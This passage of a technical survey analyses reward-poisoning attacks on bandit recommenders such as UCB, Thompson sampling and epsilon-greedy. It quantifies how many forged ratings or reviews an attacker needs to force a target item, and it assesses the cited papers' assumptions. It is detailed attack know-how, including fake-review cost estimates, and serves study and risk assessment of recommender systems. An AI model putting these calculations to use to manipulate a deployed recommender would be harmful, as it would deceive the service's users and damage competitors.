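ACE makes many moderate changes, whereas the UCB attack makes one huge change. Starting at round 500 of the running example, the attacker would first subtract 0.447 from the visitor's reward of 0.8, leaving a valid reward of 0.353. But the rival's average would fall only to 0.792, and UCB would play it again. If we ignore the other eight arms, the attacker would need about 80 such forgeries in a row, with a total change of about 36, before the target first overtook the rival. That total is close to the 34.3 of the UCB attack's single forgery, but UCB would return to the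 rival sooner. ACE can also push rewards outside the valid scale, since the same formula subtracts 1.02 from a reward of 0.8 when each arm has just one record.

Liu and Shroff compared ACE with the attacks of Jun and colleagues on a two-armed bandit over 100,000 rounds. ACE changed rewards by slightly more in total against ε-greedy and by much more against UCB. This is probably because the specialised attack lowers the rival arm's rewards so far that UCB rarely plays it again, while ACE makes the rival look only somewhat worse than the target, so UCB keeps trying it.

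They present their theorem as the first evidence that no bandit algorithm can be immune to this kind of attack. But the theorem covers only learners with logarithmic regret, and a designer can accept higher regret in exchange for protection. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, have since proposed learners for an attacker who sees the played arm before changing its reward. The regret bounds of these learners grow with the total amount by which the attacker can change rewards.

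### How cheap an attack on UCB can get

Without advance knowledge of the horizon, Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB costs on the order of log T. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced this to √log T by letting the margin grow with every play. When the learner plays a rival for the n-th time, the attacker lowers its average to

μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − 3σ · 1.1ⁿ.

UCB's bonus at round t is at most 3σ√log t. The margin exceeds this bound once 1.1ⁿ passes √log t, and the learner then does not play the rival again until t has grown a great deal. Over a million rounds, the learner plays each rival at most 14 times, compared with 57 under the attack with Δ₀ = 0.15. Over a trillion rounds, the limit is only 18.

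Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. Suppose that the learner has played a rival N times by the end. To keep UCB away from it, the attacker must have lowered its average by roughly its lead plus its bonus, L + 3σ√(log T/N). Over N records, this requires a total change of about

N·L + 3σ√(N log T).

Both terms grow with N, so the attacker does best when the learner plays the rival as rarely as possible. Even at N = 1, the attacker must change rewards by a total on the order of L + σ√log T. This lower bound offers the operator little protection, since √log T rises by only 41% when the horizon goes from a thousand rounds to a million.

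ε-greedy holds out better in this respect. Its random rounds bring up each rival on the order of log T times whatever the attacker does, and he has to cancel the rival's lead each time. Zuo derives a lower bound of order L·log T for the usual schedule, so the attack of Jun and colleagues on ε-greedy is close to the best possible. Zuo concludes that UCB may be the easiest of the common algorithms to exploit. A later version of the work, Zuo (2024), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, extends the attack to Thompson sampling and, along with two defences, gives matching lower bounds for all three learners.

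These reductions come from even larger changes to individual rewards. Zuo notes that an attacker who knows the horizon can attack each rival once, at the start, and put its average more than 3σ√log T below the target's. In the running example that gap is 1.1, which is more than the whole reward scale. A rival that had received only zeros would trail the target by just 0.5. An attacker who has to submit valid rewards therefore cannot use the known attack on UCB that requires the smallest total change to rewards.

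### Attacks that keep rewards within the scale

A played-arm attacker can succeed with valid rewards against some learners. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) showed this for the adversarial bandit problem, in which the rewards follow no fixed distribution and may be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Learners for this problem, such as the standard algorithm Exp3, choose arms at random with probabilities that depend on past results. Their regret grows like T^a, where a is at least 1/2.

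Ma and Zhou work with losses, but the attack is the same for rewards. The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and sets the reward of every rival that the learner plays to 0. If the target's reward is always at least some fixed amount ρ, each play of a rival adds at least ρ to the learner's regret. The learner's regret guarantee of order T^a then limits such plays to the order of T^a/ρ, and the attacker changes the reward by at most 1 on each. The attacker has to know a but not the algorithm.

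In one experiment, the target arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the only other arm always gave 1. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the target 1.5% of the time without an attack and 98.5% of the time with it. The attacker changed about 14,500 rewards from 1 to 0, so the total change was also about 14,500. This is far above the totals in the running example, but Exp3 explores more than UCB, so the figure doesn't show how much extra change is needed to keep the forged rewards within the scale.

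If the target's reward is sometimes 0, setting the rivals' rewards to 0 only produces a tie. Ma and Zhou then also raise the target's reward, to at least t^(−1/4) for Exp3, which is about 0.03 by round one million. The attacker changes rewards in nearly every round, but the total change stays on the order of T^(3/4) because, with the rivals at 0, the target needs only a small and shrinking advantage. In a test where the target's reward was always 0 and the rival's was always 1, the attack raised the target's share of plays from 0.8% to 92.4% over a million rounds, with a total change of about 114,000. A version of Exp3 built to withstand corruption resisted the attack better, but it still played the target in about half of the rounds even when set to expect a very large attack budget.

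An attacker can also stay within the reward scale by changing which arm the environment plays, so that every reward is real. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) describes such an attack. For example, when the learner chooses a popular video, the attacker makes the page show a dull one, and the learner records the visitor's short viewing time under the popular video. Whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker swaps in the arm he estimates to be the worst from his own records. All the non-target arms then look about as bad as that arm, and UCB settles on the target after a number of swaps of order log T.

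This attack fails if the target is itself the worst arm, because the attacker has no worse arm to swap in and can at best make the other arms look equal to the target. Liu and Lai prove that, with a budget of order log T, no such attack can then keep the number of times UCB plays the other arms below order T^b, for any b under 9/(64K). This guarantee is very weak, since with ten arms b is below about 0.014 and T^b is at most about 1.2 after a million rounds. The tie between the arms matters more in practice, because it gives UCB no lasting basis for favoring the target.

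## Estimating the damage when records can be added for any arm

Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that an any-arm attacker can take over UCB even if he cannot alter genuine feedback and every reward he forges lies within the valid range. The number of records he must forge grows only logarithmically with the horizon. But he needs more forgeries than a played-arm attacker who can send any number. In the running example, the played-arm attacker replaced a single reward with −33.5, whereas an attacker limited to zeros needs more than a hundred forgeries against the same rival.

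### The fake data injection model

In the fake data injection model, the attacker can add a batch of (arm, reward) pairs between any two plays. He can't forge a reward below r_min, the bottom of the valid range. If he adds one reward of zero for the rival just before round 500, the rival's average falls from 0.8 to 0.786, its count rises from 56 to 57, and the next visitor arrives in round 501.

A forged zero reduces the rival's average reward and increases its count, which shrinks its exploration bonus, so both changes lower its UCB index. A forged perfect score for the target raises its average but also shrinks its bonus.

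Each forged record uses up one round of the horizon, so an attacker who forges 1,000 records over a million rounds leaves 999,000 for genuine visitors. This accounting suits a learner that counts rounds by the entries in its event log. It slightly understates the attacker's success, because the attacker forges records only for rival arms and each forgery counts as a round in which the target was not chosen.

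At the moment of injection, the attacker uses the current averages and counts of the target and the rival, the noise parameter σ and the logarithm of the horizon, so he does not need the true means. Because only the logarithm of the horizon enters, a poor guess of the horizon has little effect. He can read the averages and counts from public ratings if the learner uses those, but he must estimate them if it learns from clicks.

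In this model, the attacker can add records for an arm that the learner has never played, and the learner uses them in its next choice. In the offline attacks that Liu and Shroff studied, the attacker instead changes rewards in a fixed log of arms that the learner played, and the learner then trains on that log once.

### Why a suppressed arm stays suppressed

The attacks rest on a lemma about how long UCB avoids an arm with a poor average. It compares the rival with a lower benchmark for the target,

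ℓ̂_K = μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − 3σδ₀,

where β is the same error bound as in the played-arm attacks and δ₀ is a positive number that the attacker chooses. Suppose that the rival has N_i records and that its average is at or below ℓ̂_K. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB does not play it again until at least round exp(N_i·δ₀²). The proof takes four steps.

1. The attacker leaves the target's records alone. As in the played-arm attack on UCB, the target's average therefore never drops below μ̂_K − 2β(N_K), with probability at least 1 − δ.
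2. While UCB does not play the rival, the rival's average and count stay the same. Only its bonus, 3σ√(log t/N_i), grows.
3. Before round exp(N_i·δ₀²), log t is smaller than N_i·δ₀², so the bonus is smaller than 3σδ₀. The rival's index is therefore below μ̂_K − 2β(N_K).
4. The target's index is at least as high as its average, so it exceeds the rival's index. UCB plays the target or some third arm, and the rival's average and count again stay as they were.

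The second step assumes that the rival receives genuine feedback only when the learner plays it. On an open rating site, diners also rate restaurants the app did not recommend, and their ratings would gradually raise the rival's average again.

The same reasoning gives an exact return time for any average. In the running example, μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) is 0.349 and 3σ is 0.3. A rival with N records and an average m below 0.349 cannot return before round exp(N·((0.349 − m)/0.3)²). Adding forged zeros to 56 records with an average of 0.8 has the following effect.

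| Zeros added | Records | Average | Earliest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 156 | 0.287 | round 700 |
| 105 | 161 | 0.278 | round 7,100 |
| 110 | 166 | 0.270 | round 94,000 |
| 115 | 171 | 0.262 | round 1.6 million |

Every five extra zeros make the time until this rival returns at least ten times longer. Thirty zeros were enough to put it just behind the target temporarily, and 115 will keep it behind for the whole horizon.

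### One record, one batch or many small batches

An early version of the preprint by Zeng and colleagues begins with an attack that ignores the valid reward range. The attacker waits until a rival arm has log T/δ₀² records, rounded up, and then adds one record that lowers the arm's average to the benchmark. In the running example with δ₀ = 0.5, the rival has just reached the required 56 records, and the benchmark is 0.199, as in the played-arm attack. The forged reward is again −33.5, because both attackers add one false record to the same history.

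*Simultaneous injection* replaces this record with a batch of the lowest valid rewards. The trigger is the same, and the attacker adds

n_i = (μ̂_i − ℓ̂_K)/(ℓ̂_K − r_min) · N_i

records, rounded up, each with reward r_min. This is the smallest number that brings the rival's average down to the benchmark. In the running example it is 0.601/0.199 × 56, or 170 zeros. The rival then has 226 records with an average of 0.198. When the next genuine visitor arrives, in round 670, its index is 0.249 and the target's is 0.608.

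The formula gives more zeros than the attacker needs, since the table shows that 115 are enough. Its trigger is set so that the 56 genuine records alone would keep the learner from returning to the rival for a million rounds, which ignores that the zeros also raise the record count. With 226 records, the lemma rules out a return before round 10²⁴.

A larger δ₀ lets the attacker strike earlier, when there are fewer genuine rewards to outweigh, but it also lowers the benchmark. If the target already has its 50 records, an attacker using δ₀ = 0.7 strikes at 29 records and needs 139 zeros. With δ₀ = 1 he strikes at 14 records but needs 217 zeros, because the benchmark is only 0.049. When δ₀ is above about 1.16, the benchmark is negative and no number of zeros can bring the average down to it.

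A site may notice 170 zeros arriving at once. *Periodic bounded injection* therefore limits the attacker to f forged records at a time and requires a minimum delay between batches for the same arm. The attacker uses the exponential formula to calculate how long the learner will avoid the rival arm after each batch, and sends the next batch before the learner plays that arm again. The attack's guarantee holds only if the site's minimum delay is no longer than this period.

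The guarantee also needs a fairly large first batch. In the early version of the preprint, the formula for the delay squares the difference between the target's lower bound and the rival's average, so it gives a long delay even when the rival is far ahead. With f = 5 in the running example, the rival's average is 0.734 after the first batch, and UCB plays the rival immediately. The formula makes sense in this example only if the first batch contains about 100 zeros.

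This gap in the proof does not protect the service. Leaving aside the other eight arms, suppose that the attacker sends five zeros before each genuine play. The target overtakes the rival after seven batches, and UCB plays the rival only six times between them. The attacker then has about two dozen rounds to send the next batch before the rival catches up. If he keeps to this schedule, he needs about 190 zeros to bring the rival's average down to the benchmark, compared with 170 in a single batch. Such a small limit on batch size therefore delays him but only slightly increases the number of zeros he needs.

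### How the bill grows

For simultaneous injection, Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB plays the target in all but on the order of

Σ_i (μ_i − r_min + β(log T/δ₀²)) / (μ_K − r_min − 3β(1) − 3σδ₀) · (log T)/δ₀²

rounds. Writing L_i for a rival's lead over the target, the total deviation from the true means is at most of order

Σ_i (μ_i − r_min)(L_i + 4β(1) + 3σδ₀) / (μ_K − r_min − 3β(1) − 3σδ₀) · (log T)/δ₀².

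Both sums are over the rival arms and grow like K log T for fixed δ₀ and reward scale. Zeng and colleagues (2026) find the same order for attacks before deployment when the target arm's mean reward is well above the minimum reward.

In the running example, 170 zeros for each of nine rivals make 1,530 forged records, or 0.15% of the horizon. This is an upper estimate, because 170 is the number for the rival with the highest average. The forged records and about 500 genuine plays of the rivals take up about 2,000 rounds, and the target gets the rest. The service loses the equivalent of close to 300,000 fully watched videos, or nearly 200 per forged record. Extending the horizon from a million rounds to a billion would raise the number of zeros for the highest-average rival only from 170 to 252.

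The attacker needs few forged records only if he starts early. Suppose he discovers the service after the rival has gathered 100,000 genuine records with the same average of 0.8, while the target still has 50. He then needs about 131,000 zeros for this rival alone, because the number of forgeries rises in proportion to the genuine rewards they have to outweigh. An assessor should therefore check how much history the leading arms already have, which a bound in terms of T alone leaves out.

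Suppressing the rival also takes more zeros when the target's average is lower. If that average were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the smallest sufficient batch would rise from 115 zeros to 407. As the target's average approaches the bottom of the scale, suppression becomes impossible in practice, and the attacker has to promote the target as well.

The early version claimed an even lower cost, of order √log T, for the batch attack when δ₀ grows like √log T. This is possible with unbounded rewards but not on a fixed scale. The benchmark has to stay above r_min, so 3σδ₀ cannot exceed the distance between the target's mean and the bottom of the scale. The same limit rules out Zuo's lowest-cost attack on UCB.

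### Learners other than UCB

Zeng and colleagues extend the argument to any learner that seldom plays an arm once its average stays below the target's. They call such learners *suppression-bounded*. For each rival there must be a number B_i such that, if the rival's average remains below the target's from some round until the end, the learner plays it at most B_i more times, except with a small probability. The attacker then injects enough minimum rewards to outweigh the genuine rewards that the rival already has and those it may still collect:

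n_i > (U_i − L_K)/(L_K − r_min) · (N_i + B_i).

Here N_i counts only genuine records, U_i = μ̂_i + 2β(N_i) is a cautious upper estimate of the rival's average, and L_K = μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) is a cautious lower estimate of the target's. (This L_K is an average, not one of the leads L_i.)

The batch size keeps the rival's average below the target's as long as the rival has had no more than B_i further plays. During that time, the learner's own rule prevents it from playing the rival more than B_i further times. The argument is therefore not circular, even though the rival's low average and its rare plays each depend on the other.

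For ε-greedy, B_i is roughly the number of random rounds expected to show the rival, plus a margin in case it is shown more often. In the running example with c = 1, the expected number between round 500 and round one million is 7.6, and B_i is about 18. The attacker needs 127 zeros for this rival. Random rounds will still show it a few times, but the genuine rewards from those rounds cannot restore its lead.

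This attack takes far more fabricated records against a learner that explores at a constant rate. If ε-greedy picked a random arm in 10% of all rounds, each rival would come up about 10,000 times in a million rounds. The formula would then give about 17,700 zeros for this one rival, and the number would grow in proportion to the horizon. A fixed share of such a learner's rounds are random, so it never plays the target in T − o(T) rounds and the theorem doesn't cover it. The attacker could still make it play the target in the other 90% of rounds, and could add the zeros over time instead of all in advance.

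UCB and Thompson sampling are also suppression-bounded, with B_i of order log T. The bound for Thompson sampling contains a constant that the proof does not specify, so an assessor can tell how the bound grows with T but can't calculate its value. Zeng and colleagues regard the general result as coarser than their separate analyses of the two algorithms, which include no allowance for later plays.

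### The experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with UCB as the learner and a horizon of a million rounds. The learner played the target arm in 99.68% of rounds and other arms in about 3,200 rounds. When the attacker forged the same number of records at random times, the learner played the target arm in 0.02% of rounds.

The running example shows why timing matters so much. An attacker who spreads 170 zeros for the rival over a million rounds adds about one every 5,900 rounds, while the rival collects thousands of genuine rewards averaging 0.8, so its average barely moves. If the 170 zeros arrive before round 500, they outnumber the genuine records three to one, and UCB then stops collecting genuine records for that arm. Both attackers can choose the arm, so this comparison does not measure the value of that choice.

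According to the early version of the preprint, the experimenters recorded only whether a user had interacted with a film. They kept the 1,000 most active users and the 1,000 most popular films, and drew ten films at random as the arms for each trial. A film's reward was the share of users who had interacted with it, and the film with the fewest interactions was the target. The genuine preferences come from real people, but the learner, the visitors' arrival and the attack are simulated. The experiments therefore test the algorithm on realistic differences between arms but leave out anything a platform might do about suspicious accounts.

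The Thompson sampling experiment ran 20 times with δ₀ = 1 and ten artificial arms, whose means ranged from 0.9 down to 0.45 and whose rewards were normally distributed with σ = 0.05. Over a million rounds, both the single-batch attack and the periodic one gave the target 99.99% of plays with an average of 17.65 forged records. The attack with one unbounded record per rival reached the same share with nine records, while random timing at the same attack cost gave the target only 0.01%.

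Fewer than 18 forged records determine almost a million of Thompson sampling's plays. This shows that Thompson sampling is extremely easy to attack only if the forged rewards looked like genuine ones.

### Do the settings meet the assumptions?

The theorem for UCB assumes that

r_min ≤ μ_K − 3β(1) − 3σδ₀.

The lowest valid reward must be far enough below the target's mean for the attacker to push any rival under the benchmark. For rewards in [0,1], the general guarantee is σ = 0.5. With K = 10 and δ = 0.05, 3β(1) is then about 5.4, so the lowest valid reward would have to be more than 5.4 below the target's mean, which is impossible when all rewards are between 0 and 1.

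The running example does not meet the theorem's assumption, even though its σ is only 0.1. Its 3β(1) is 1.08 and its 3σδ₀ is 0.15, while the target's mean is only 0.5 above the bottom of the scale. The denominator in the theorem's bounds is therefore negative, so the bounds are meaningless. With δ₀ = 0.5, the example would meet the assumption only if σ were about 0.04 or less.

The assumption is strict because β(1) is computed as if the target had only one record. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough in practice, namely that r_min lies below the benchmark computed from the target's actual average and count at the moment of injection. In the running example, the benchmark is 0.199 and r_min is 0, so the condition holds and the figure of 170 zeros remains valid. The attacker can check this condition before forging any records.

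With σ = 0.5, even the weaker condition is hard to meet. For δ₀ = 0.5, the margin 3σδ₀ alone would be 0.75, which exceeds the target's average of 0.5, so the attacker would have to choose a δ₀ below one third. The target would also need at least 130 records before 2β(N_K) dropped below that average. If all nine rivals had a mean of 0.8, UCB would not play the target that often until about round 16,500, when each rival would have about 1,800 genuine records for the attacker to outweigh. The attacker might well succeed with less, because β is a cautious bound and a rival can fall behind long before anyone can prove that it will stay behind. But the guarantee that a few hundred zeros are enough applies only to services whose rewards vary little.

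The preprint does not state the minimum reward in the MovieLens experiment or the target film's mean reward, so readers cannot tell whether the setting met the weaker condition. If the rewards were binary and r_min was 0, the stated assumption failed, and the 99.68% result would be evidence that the attack works even where its theorem does not apply. If r_min was well below 0, the experiment tested an easier attack than one limited to fake clicks.

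For Thompson sampling, the preprint gives the arm means and σ. With σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 3β(1) is 0.54 but the target's mean is only 0.45, so the stated assumption again fails for a minimum reward of zero. The random draws are a further problem, because their standard deviation for an arm with N records is 1/√N, however small σ is. To cover a million rounds, the proof has to allow for draws of up to 8.3/√N above the arm's average.

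With δ₀ = 1, the attack occurs when a rival has 14 records, which makes the allowance 2.2. The benchmark is therefore at most 0.45 − 2.2, or about −1.8, and an average can be that low only if some of the forged rewards are negative.

We can estimate how negative the forged rewards were from the number of forgeries. An average of 17.65 records for nine rivals is about two per rival. A typical rival has a mean of 0.7, so its 14 genuine rewards add up to 9.8. For two more records to bring the average to −1.8, each must be about −19. Even if the attacker accepts one expected return to each rival over the million rounds, each forged reward must be about −11. Nearly all the genuine rewards in this experiment lie between 0.3 and 1.1.

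The supposedly bounded attack needed only twice as many records as the unbounded one, which is consistent with this estimate. The experiment confirms that a few extreme records can take control of Thompson sampling, but it does not show what an attacker limited to a rating form could do.

An attacker who can send only zeros can still manipulate Thompson sampling, but he needs many more of them than against UCB. In the running example, he would need about 740 for the rival, even if we ignore the spread of the target's own draws, compared with 115 against UCB. The rival's draws don't cluster closely enough around a low average until it has about 800 records. This version of Thompson sampling is more resistant because it explores more than the example's small σ calls for, but that extra exploration lowers the service's reward when nobody is attacking.

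### Learners that the model leaves out

The model assumes that the learner needs only an arm and a reward to make an update. Some learners also need the probability with which they chose the arm. Exp3, for example, divides each reward by that probability to compensate for the rounds in which it didn't play the arm. If it plays an arm with probability 0.02 and receives a reward of 0.8, it adds 40 to its estimate of the arm's total reward. A fabricated record doesn't come from a play, so it has no such probability, and its effect depends on how the engineers built the system.

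If the system looks up the probability in its own log of plays, it finds none for a forged record and can discard it. The attacker then has to wait until the system actually shows the arm. If the system fills the gap with the arm's current probability, a forged reward of 1 for a target with probability 0.02 counts as 50. Forged zeros for a rival may have no effect, because zero divided by any probability is zero. (In versions of Exp3 that work with losses, a zero reward becomes a loss of 1 and counts against the rival.) The most dangerous design accepts a probability that arrives with the record, because an attacker can claim a tiny one and give a valid reward as much weight as he likes.

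The analysis also excludes learners that forget old records. A service whose users' tastes change might use only the latest 10,000 records. Forged zeros would then drop out after 10,000 rounds, and the attacker would have to renew them about a hundred times over a million rounds. The total number of forged records would grow in proportion to the horizon, although each renewal might need only a few, since the rival arm's genuine records drop out as well.

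Zeng and colleagues also leave contextual bandits to future work. These learners use features of the visitor or the item and usually fit one model for all arms. A false record for one restaurant can therefore change the estimates for similar ones, which may help the attacker or lower the target's own score. Finally, the learner Zeng and colleagues study accepts every record. Their counts of forged records include only those that enter the learner's history, so if a filter stops half of the attacker's submissions, he has to submit twice as many.

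## Estimating the damage when the target is promoted before deployment

The attacks on UCB described so far lower the rival arms' apparent rewards, which becomes impossible in practice when the target's mean is near the bottom of the reward scale. Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can still succeed with only valid rewards by also forging favourable records for the target. Over a million rounds, however, this attack can require forged records equal to about 12% of the horizon, compared with 0.15% in the running example, where the target had a mean of 0.5 and rewards varied less.

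### Why neither suppression nor promotion is enough

Two changes to the running example show the difficulty. First, the service now records only whether a visitor likes the video, as 1 or 0, so σ is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Second, almost nobody likes the target, so its mean is close to 0, while the popular rival still has a mean of 0.8.

Suppose the attacker only suppresses rivals. A rival with N records, all zeros, has an index of 1.5 × √(log t/N), which consists entirely of the exploration bonus. By the end of the horizon, the target has up to a million records with an average near 0, so its index is also almost entirely bonus. The rival stays behind only if its bonus is no larger than the target's, so the attacker needs about a million zeros for each rival.

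Now suppose the attacker only promotes the target. Genuine zeros keep arriving for the target and dilute his fabricated perfect scores. To hold the target's average at 0.8, he needs four perfect scores for every genuine zero, so the amount of tampering also grows linearly with the horizon, as it did for a played-arm attacker who only raised the target's rewards.

Each method reduces the amount of manipulation the other requires. When the rivals' averages are close to zero, the target's average has to be only slightly above zero. A moderate number of zero rewards is then enough to keep each rival's average below the target's.

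### How far to raise the target

In the warm-start attack of Zeng and colleagues (2026), the attacker can act only before launch and wants UCB to play the target arm in every round afterward. The attacker sees the genuine log and knows the learner's rule, the reward range and the horizon T, which includes the logged records.

The attacker chooses a threshold of r_min + ρ, where r_min is the lowest reward. He then adds enough maximum rewards to keep the target arm's average above the threshold for the whole horizon, and enough minimum rewards to keep every other arm's index below the target's.

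Write R for the width of the reward scale and n_K for the number of perfect scores. In the worst case, all the target's genuine rewards equal r_min. After T of them, its average is

r_min + R·n_K/(n_K + T),

or roughly r_min + R·n_K/T if n_K is much smaller than T. Holding the average at the threshold therefore takes about Tρ/R perfect scores.

A rival with N records, nearly all of them r_min, has an index of about r_min + 3σ√(log T/N) at the end of the horizon. For this to be no higher than the threshold, N must be at least 9σ² log T/ρ². The total number of forged records, for the target and K − 1 rivals, is therefore about

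Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ².

A higher threshold costs more on the target but saves records on the rivals. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ρ³ = 18Rσ²(K − 1) log T/T,

and the total at this threshold is

Λ_T = 3 · (9σ²(K − 1)T² log T/(4R²))^(1/3).

This grows like T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), which is sublinear because the best threshold falls as the horizon grows.

When the total number of forged records is at its minimum, two thirds of them go to the target. Raising the threshold by 1% increases the target's forged records by about 1% and reduces the rivals' by about 2%, because the number needed for the rivals depends on the square of ρ. At the minimum, the increase and the reduction are the same number of records, so the target gets twice as many as all the rivals together.

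The attacker does not need to act again after deployment. As in the suppression attacks, the rivals' records don't change while UCB plays the target, and the attacker has already allowed for genuine rewards diluting the target's average and for the rivals' bonuses growing up to round T. The attack can fail only if the target's genuine rewards are unusually low, and the error bound β limits the probability of that to δ.

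### What "sublinear" means at a million rounds

In the modified example, R is 1 and the best ρ is 0.082. To leading order, the attacker forges about 82,400 likes for the target and 41,200 zeros for the nine rivals, or about 4,600 zeros each. The service then shows the target to the remaining 876,000 or so visitors. If the best rival has a mean of 0.8, the service loses about 700,000 likes, which is fewer than six per forged record. Under the suppression attack in the running example, it loses nearly 200 fully watched videos per forged record.

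With five genuine records per arm and an average of 0.8 for each rival, the exact formulas give nearly the same numbers, about 89,800 records for the target and 36,900 for the rivals.

| Horizon | Best ρ | Forged records for the target | Forged records for the rivals | Share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.167 | 16,700 | 8,400 | 25% |
| 1 million | 0.082 | 82,400 | 41,200 | 12% |
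| 1 billion | 0.0094 | 9.4 million | 4.7 million | 1.4% |

The share tends to zero, but so slowly that it drops below 1% only when the horizon exceeds about three billion rounds. Most services would notice an attack of this size at a million rounds, even though it counts as small by the usual criterion. The attacker needs somewhat fewer records when rewards vary less. With σ = 0.1, he would need about 42,000 at a million rounds, or 4.2% of the horizon.

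### Why no attack on the log can be much cheaper

Zeng and colleagues (2026) also prove a lower bound for every attack of this kind on UCB. Suppose an attack succeeds with n_K forged records for the target and M for all the rivals combined. UCB then plays the target in the last round. By then the target has close to T records, nearly all of them genuine and averaging near r_min. Even if every forged score is perfect, the target's index can exceed r_min by only about R·n_K/T.

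No rival can have an average below r_min, so its bonus alone must be no larger than this amount. That sets a minimum number of records for each rival, and if the genuine log is small, the attacker has to forge nearly all of them. Combining the two conditions gives, up to lower-order terms,

n_K² · M ≥ 9σ²(K − 1)T² log T/R².

Among pairs that satisfy this inequality, the sum n_K + M is smallest when n_K = 2M, where it equals Λ_T. Any successful attack therefore needs at least about Λ_T records, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/T, and any attack that uses only this many must have n_K = 2M.

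The inequality also shows how much a poor split raises the attacker's total. If he forges only 41,200 likes for the target, half the best number, he needs four times as many zeros for the rivals, or about 165,000, and his total rises from 123,600 to 206,000 forged records. Even if he tolerates a number of rival plays of the same order as Λ_T, he must still give a fixed fraction of his forged records to the target to keep his total at that order.

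If prices differ between arms, the 2:1 ratio applies to the money spent instead of the number of records. At the invented prices from the site with verified buyers, a favourable review of one's own product costs $14 and a bad review of a rival's costs $25. The cheapest plan would then use about 100,000 favourable reviews and 28,000 bad ones, and would cost about $2.1 million.

### The MovieLens test

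Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on the MovieLens-25M film ratings. They counted a rating of four stars or more as 1 and any other rating as 0, and drew each film's rewards at random from its ratings. The target was *Glitter*, with a mean reward of 11/669, or about 0.016. The rivals were the most-rated of the other films, σ was 0.5, and each film started with five genuine records. UCB played *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every run, at all the horizons and numbers of arms they tried. As the horizon grew, the cost approached Λ_T and the target's share of the cost approached two thirds.

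In a simulation run for comparison, a played-arm attacker had to keep rewards within the scale. His attack, called clipped suppression, changes every reward from a rival arm to 0 and leaves the target's rewards alone. With ten arms and a million rounds, UCB still played the rivals in nearly half of the rounds, so the attacker forged nearly half a million rewards without succeeding. With more arms, the target did even worse.

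The size of the failure follows from UCB's exploration bonus. If every reward of a rival is 0, UCB returns to the rival whenever its bonus exceeds the target's index. If that index were just the target's mean of 0.016, each rival would need

9σ² log T/μ_K² = 31.1/0.00027 ≈ 115,000

plays before its bonus dropped that low. Nine rivals would need more than a million plays, so the horizon would end first. The target's own bonus helps it a little. Taking that into account, the indices balance when each rival has about 53,000 plays, which gives the rivals 48% of the rounds.

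The warm-start attacker instead holds the target at 0.082, five times its true mean. The number of records needed for each rival is inversely proportional to the square of this value, so it falls by a factor of 25, to about 4,600.

The clipped attacker is a weak comparison, however, because he never raises the target's rewards. The test shows that promotion is valuable when the target is this unpopular, but not how well a played-arm attacker limited to valid rewards could do if he also promoted the target.

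### What the attacker has to get right

An attacker who injects records during deployment can misjudge the horizon without much harm, because his attack cost depends only on its logarithm. The warm-start attacker can't add records later, so he has to plan for how genuine rewards will dilute the target's average over the whole horizon. In the modified example, suppose that he uses the exact formulas to plan for a million rounds and that all the target's genuine rewards are 0. A rival's index would overtake the target's after about 1.12 million rounds. Each further play of that rival would tend to raise its average, because its genuine rewards average 0.8, so UCB would keep playing it and the attack would soon collapse. To be safe, the attacker has to plan for a longer horizon than he expects, which raises the attack cost.

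The analysis also assumes that the genuine log has a small number of records per arm, which does not grow with the horizon. In the example with five records for each of ten arms, the log contains 50 genuine records and more than 120,000 forged ones. An engineer would probably notice just from the file size. Zeng and colleagues (2026) leave larger logs to future work, since more genuine records make averages harder to move but also shrink the exploration bonuses.

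For popular rivals, the effect on the averages clearly dominates the formulas. If each rival had 10,000 genuine records averaging 0.8, the attacker would need nearly 90,000 zeros per rival just to bring the average down to 0.082. A higher threshold would reduce the total, but the attacker would still need several hundred thousand forged records. A long genuine history therefore protects a service against this attack, provided it covers the rivals.

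The number of records the attacker must forge also depends on the target's mean. If he can count on genuine rewards to keep the target's average well above r_min, he needs only one perfect score for the target, plus the zeros for its rivals. With an assured average of 0.5 in the modified example, about 130 zeros per rival would be enough, or roughly 1,200 forged records in all. The total then grows only like K log T, as in the injection attacks during deployment.

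The attacker can rely on the target's own rewards only if the log contains enough of them. With five records and σ = 0.5, the error bound is wider than the whole reward scale, so he has to plan as if the target might be worthless. He would need about 200 genuine records averaging 0.5 to be confident that the target would stay above 0.082 without manipulation. A cautious attacker may therefore corrupt as much data for a good target as he would for a worthless one.

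Zeng and colleagues (2026) say the 2:1 split may explain why sellers buy praise for their own products. The support for this is limited, because their proof that promotion is necessary covers only targets near the bottom of the scale, and sellers also buy reviews for products that customers like. They also mention that a favourable review helps the target against every competitor at once, while a bad review harms only one competitor. This reason seems to apply more widely.

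### Thompson sampling and ε-greedy

The same approach works against Thompson sampling, where the spread of the random draws also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The number of forged records needed for the rivals again falls with the square of ρ, so two thirds of the forged records go to the target. Zeng and colleagues (2026) also allow for the largest draw that might occur over the horizon, so in the modified example the attack needs about 30% more forged records than against UCB.

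ε-greedy needs different treatment, because forged records can't reduce its random exploration. The attacker has to assume that random rounds will give each rival up to B genuine rewards, possibly all perfect, and add enough zeros to outweigh them. This takes about RB/ρ zeros per rival, so the cost falls with ρ instead of its square, and the best split is 1:1. The total is about 2√(T(K − 1)B). With an exploration probability of K/t and δ = 0.05, B is 26 over a million rounds.

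| Learner | Forged records for the target | Forged records for the rivals | Share of a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 82,400 | 41,200 | 12% |
| Thompson sampling | 107,000 | 54,000 | 16% |
| ε-greedy | 15,300 | 15,300 | 3% |

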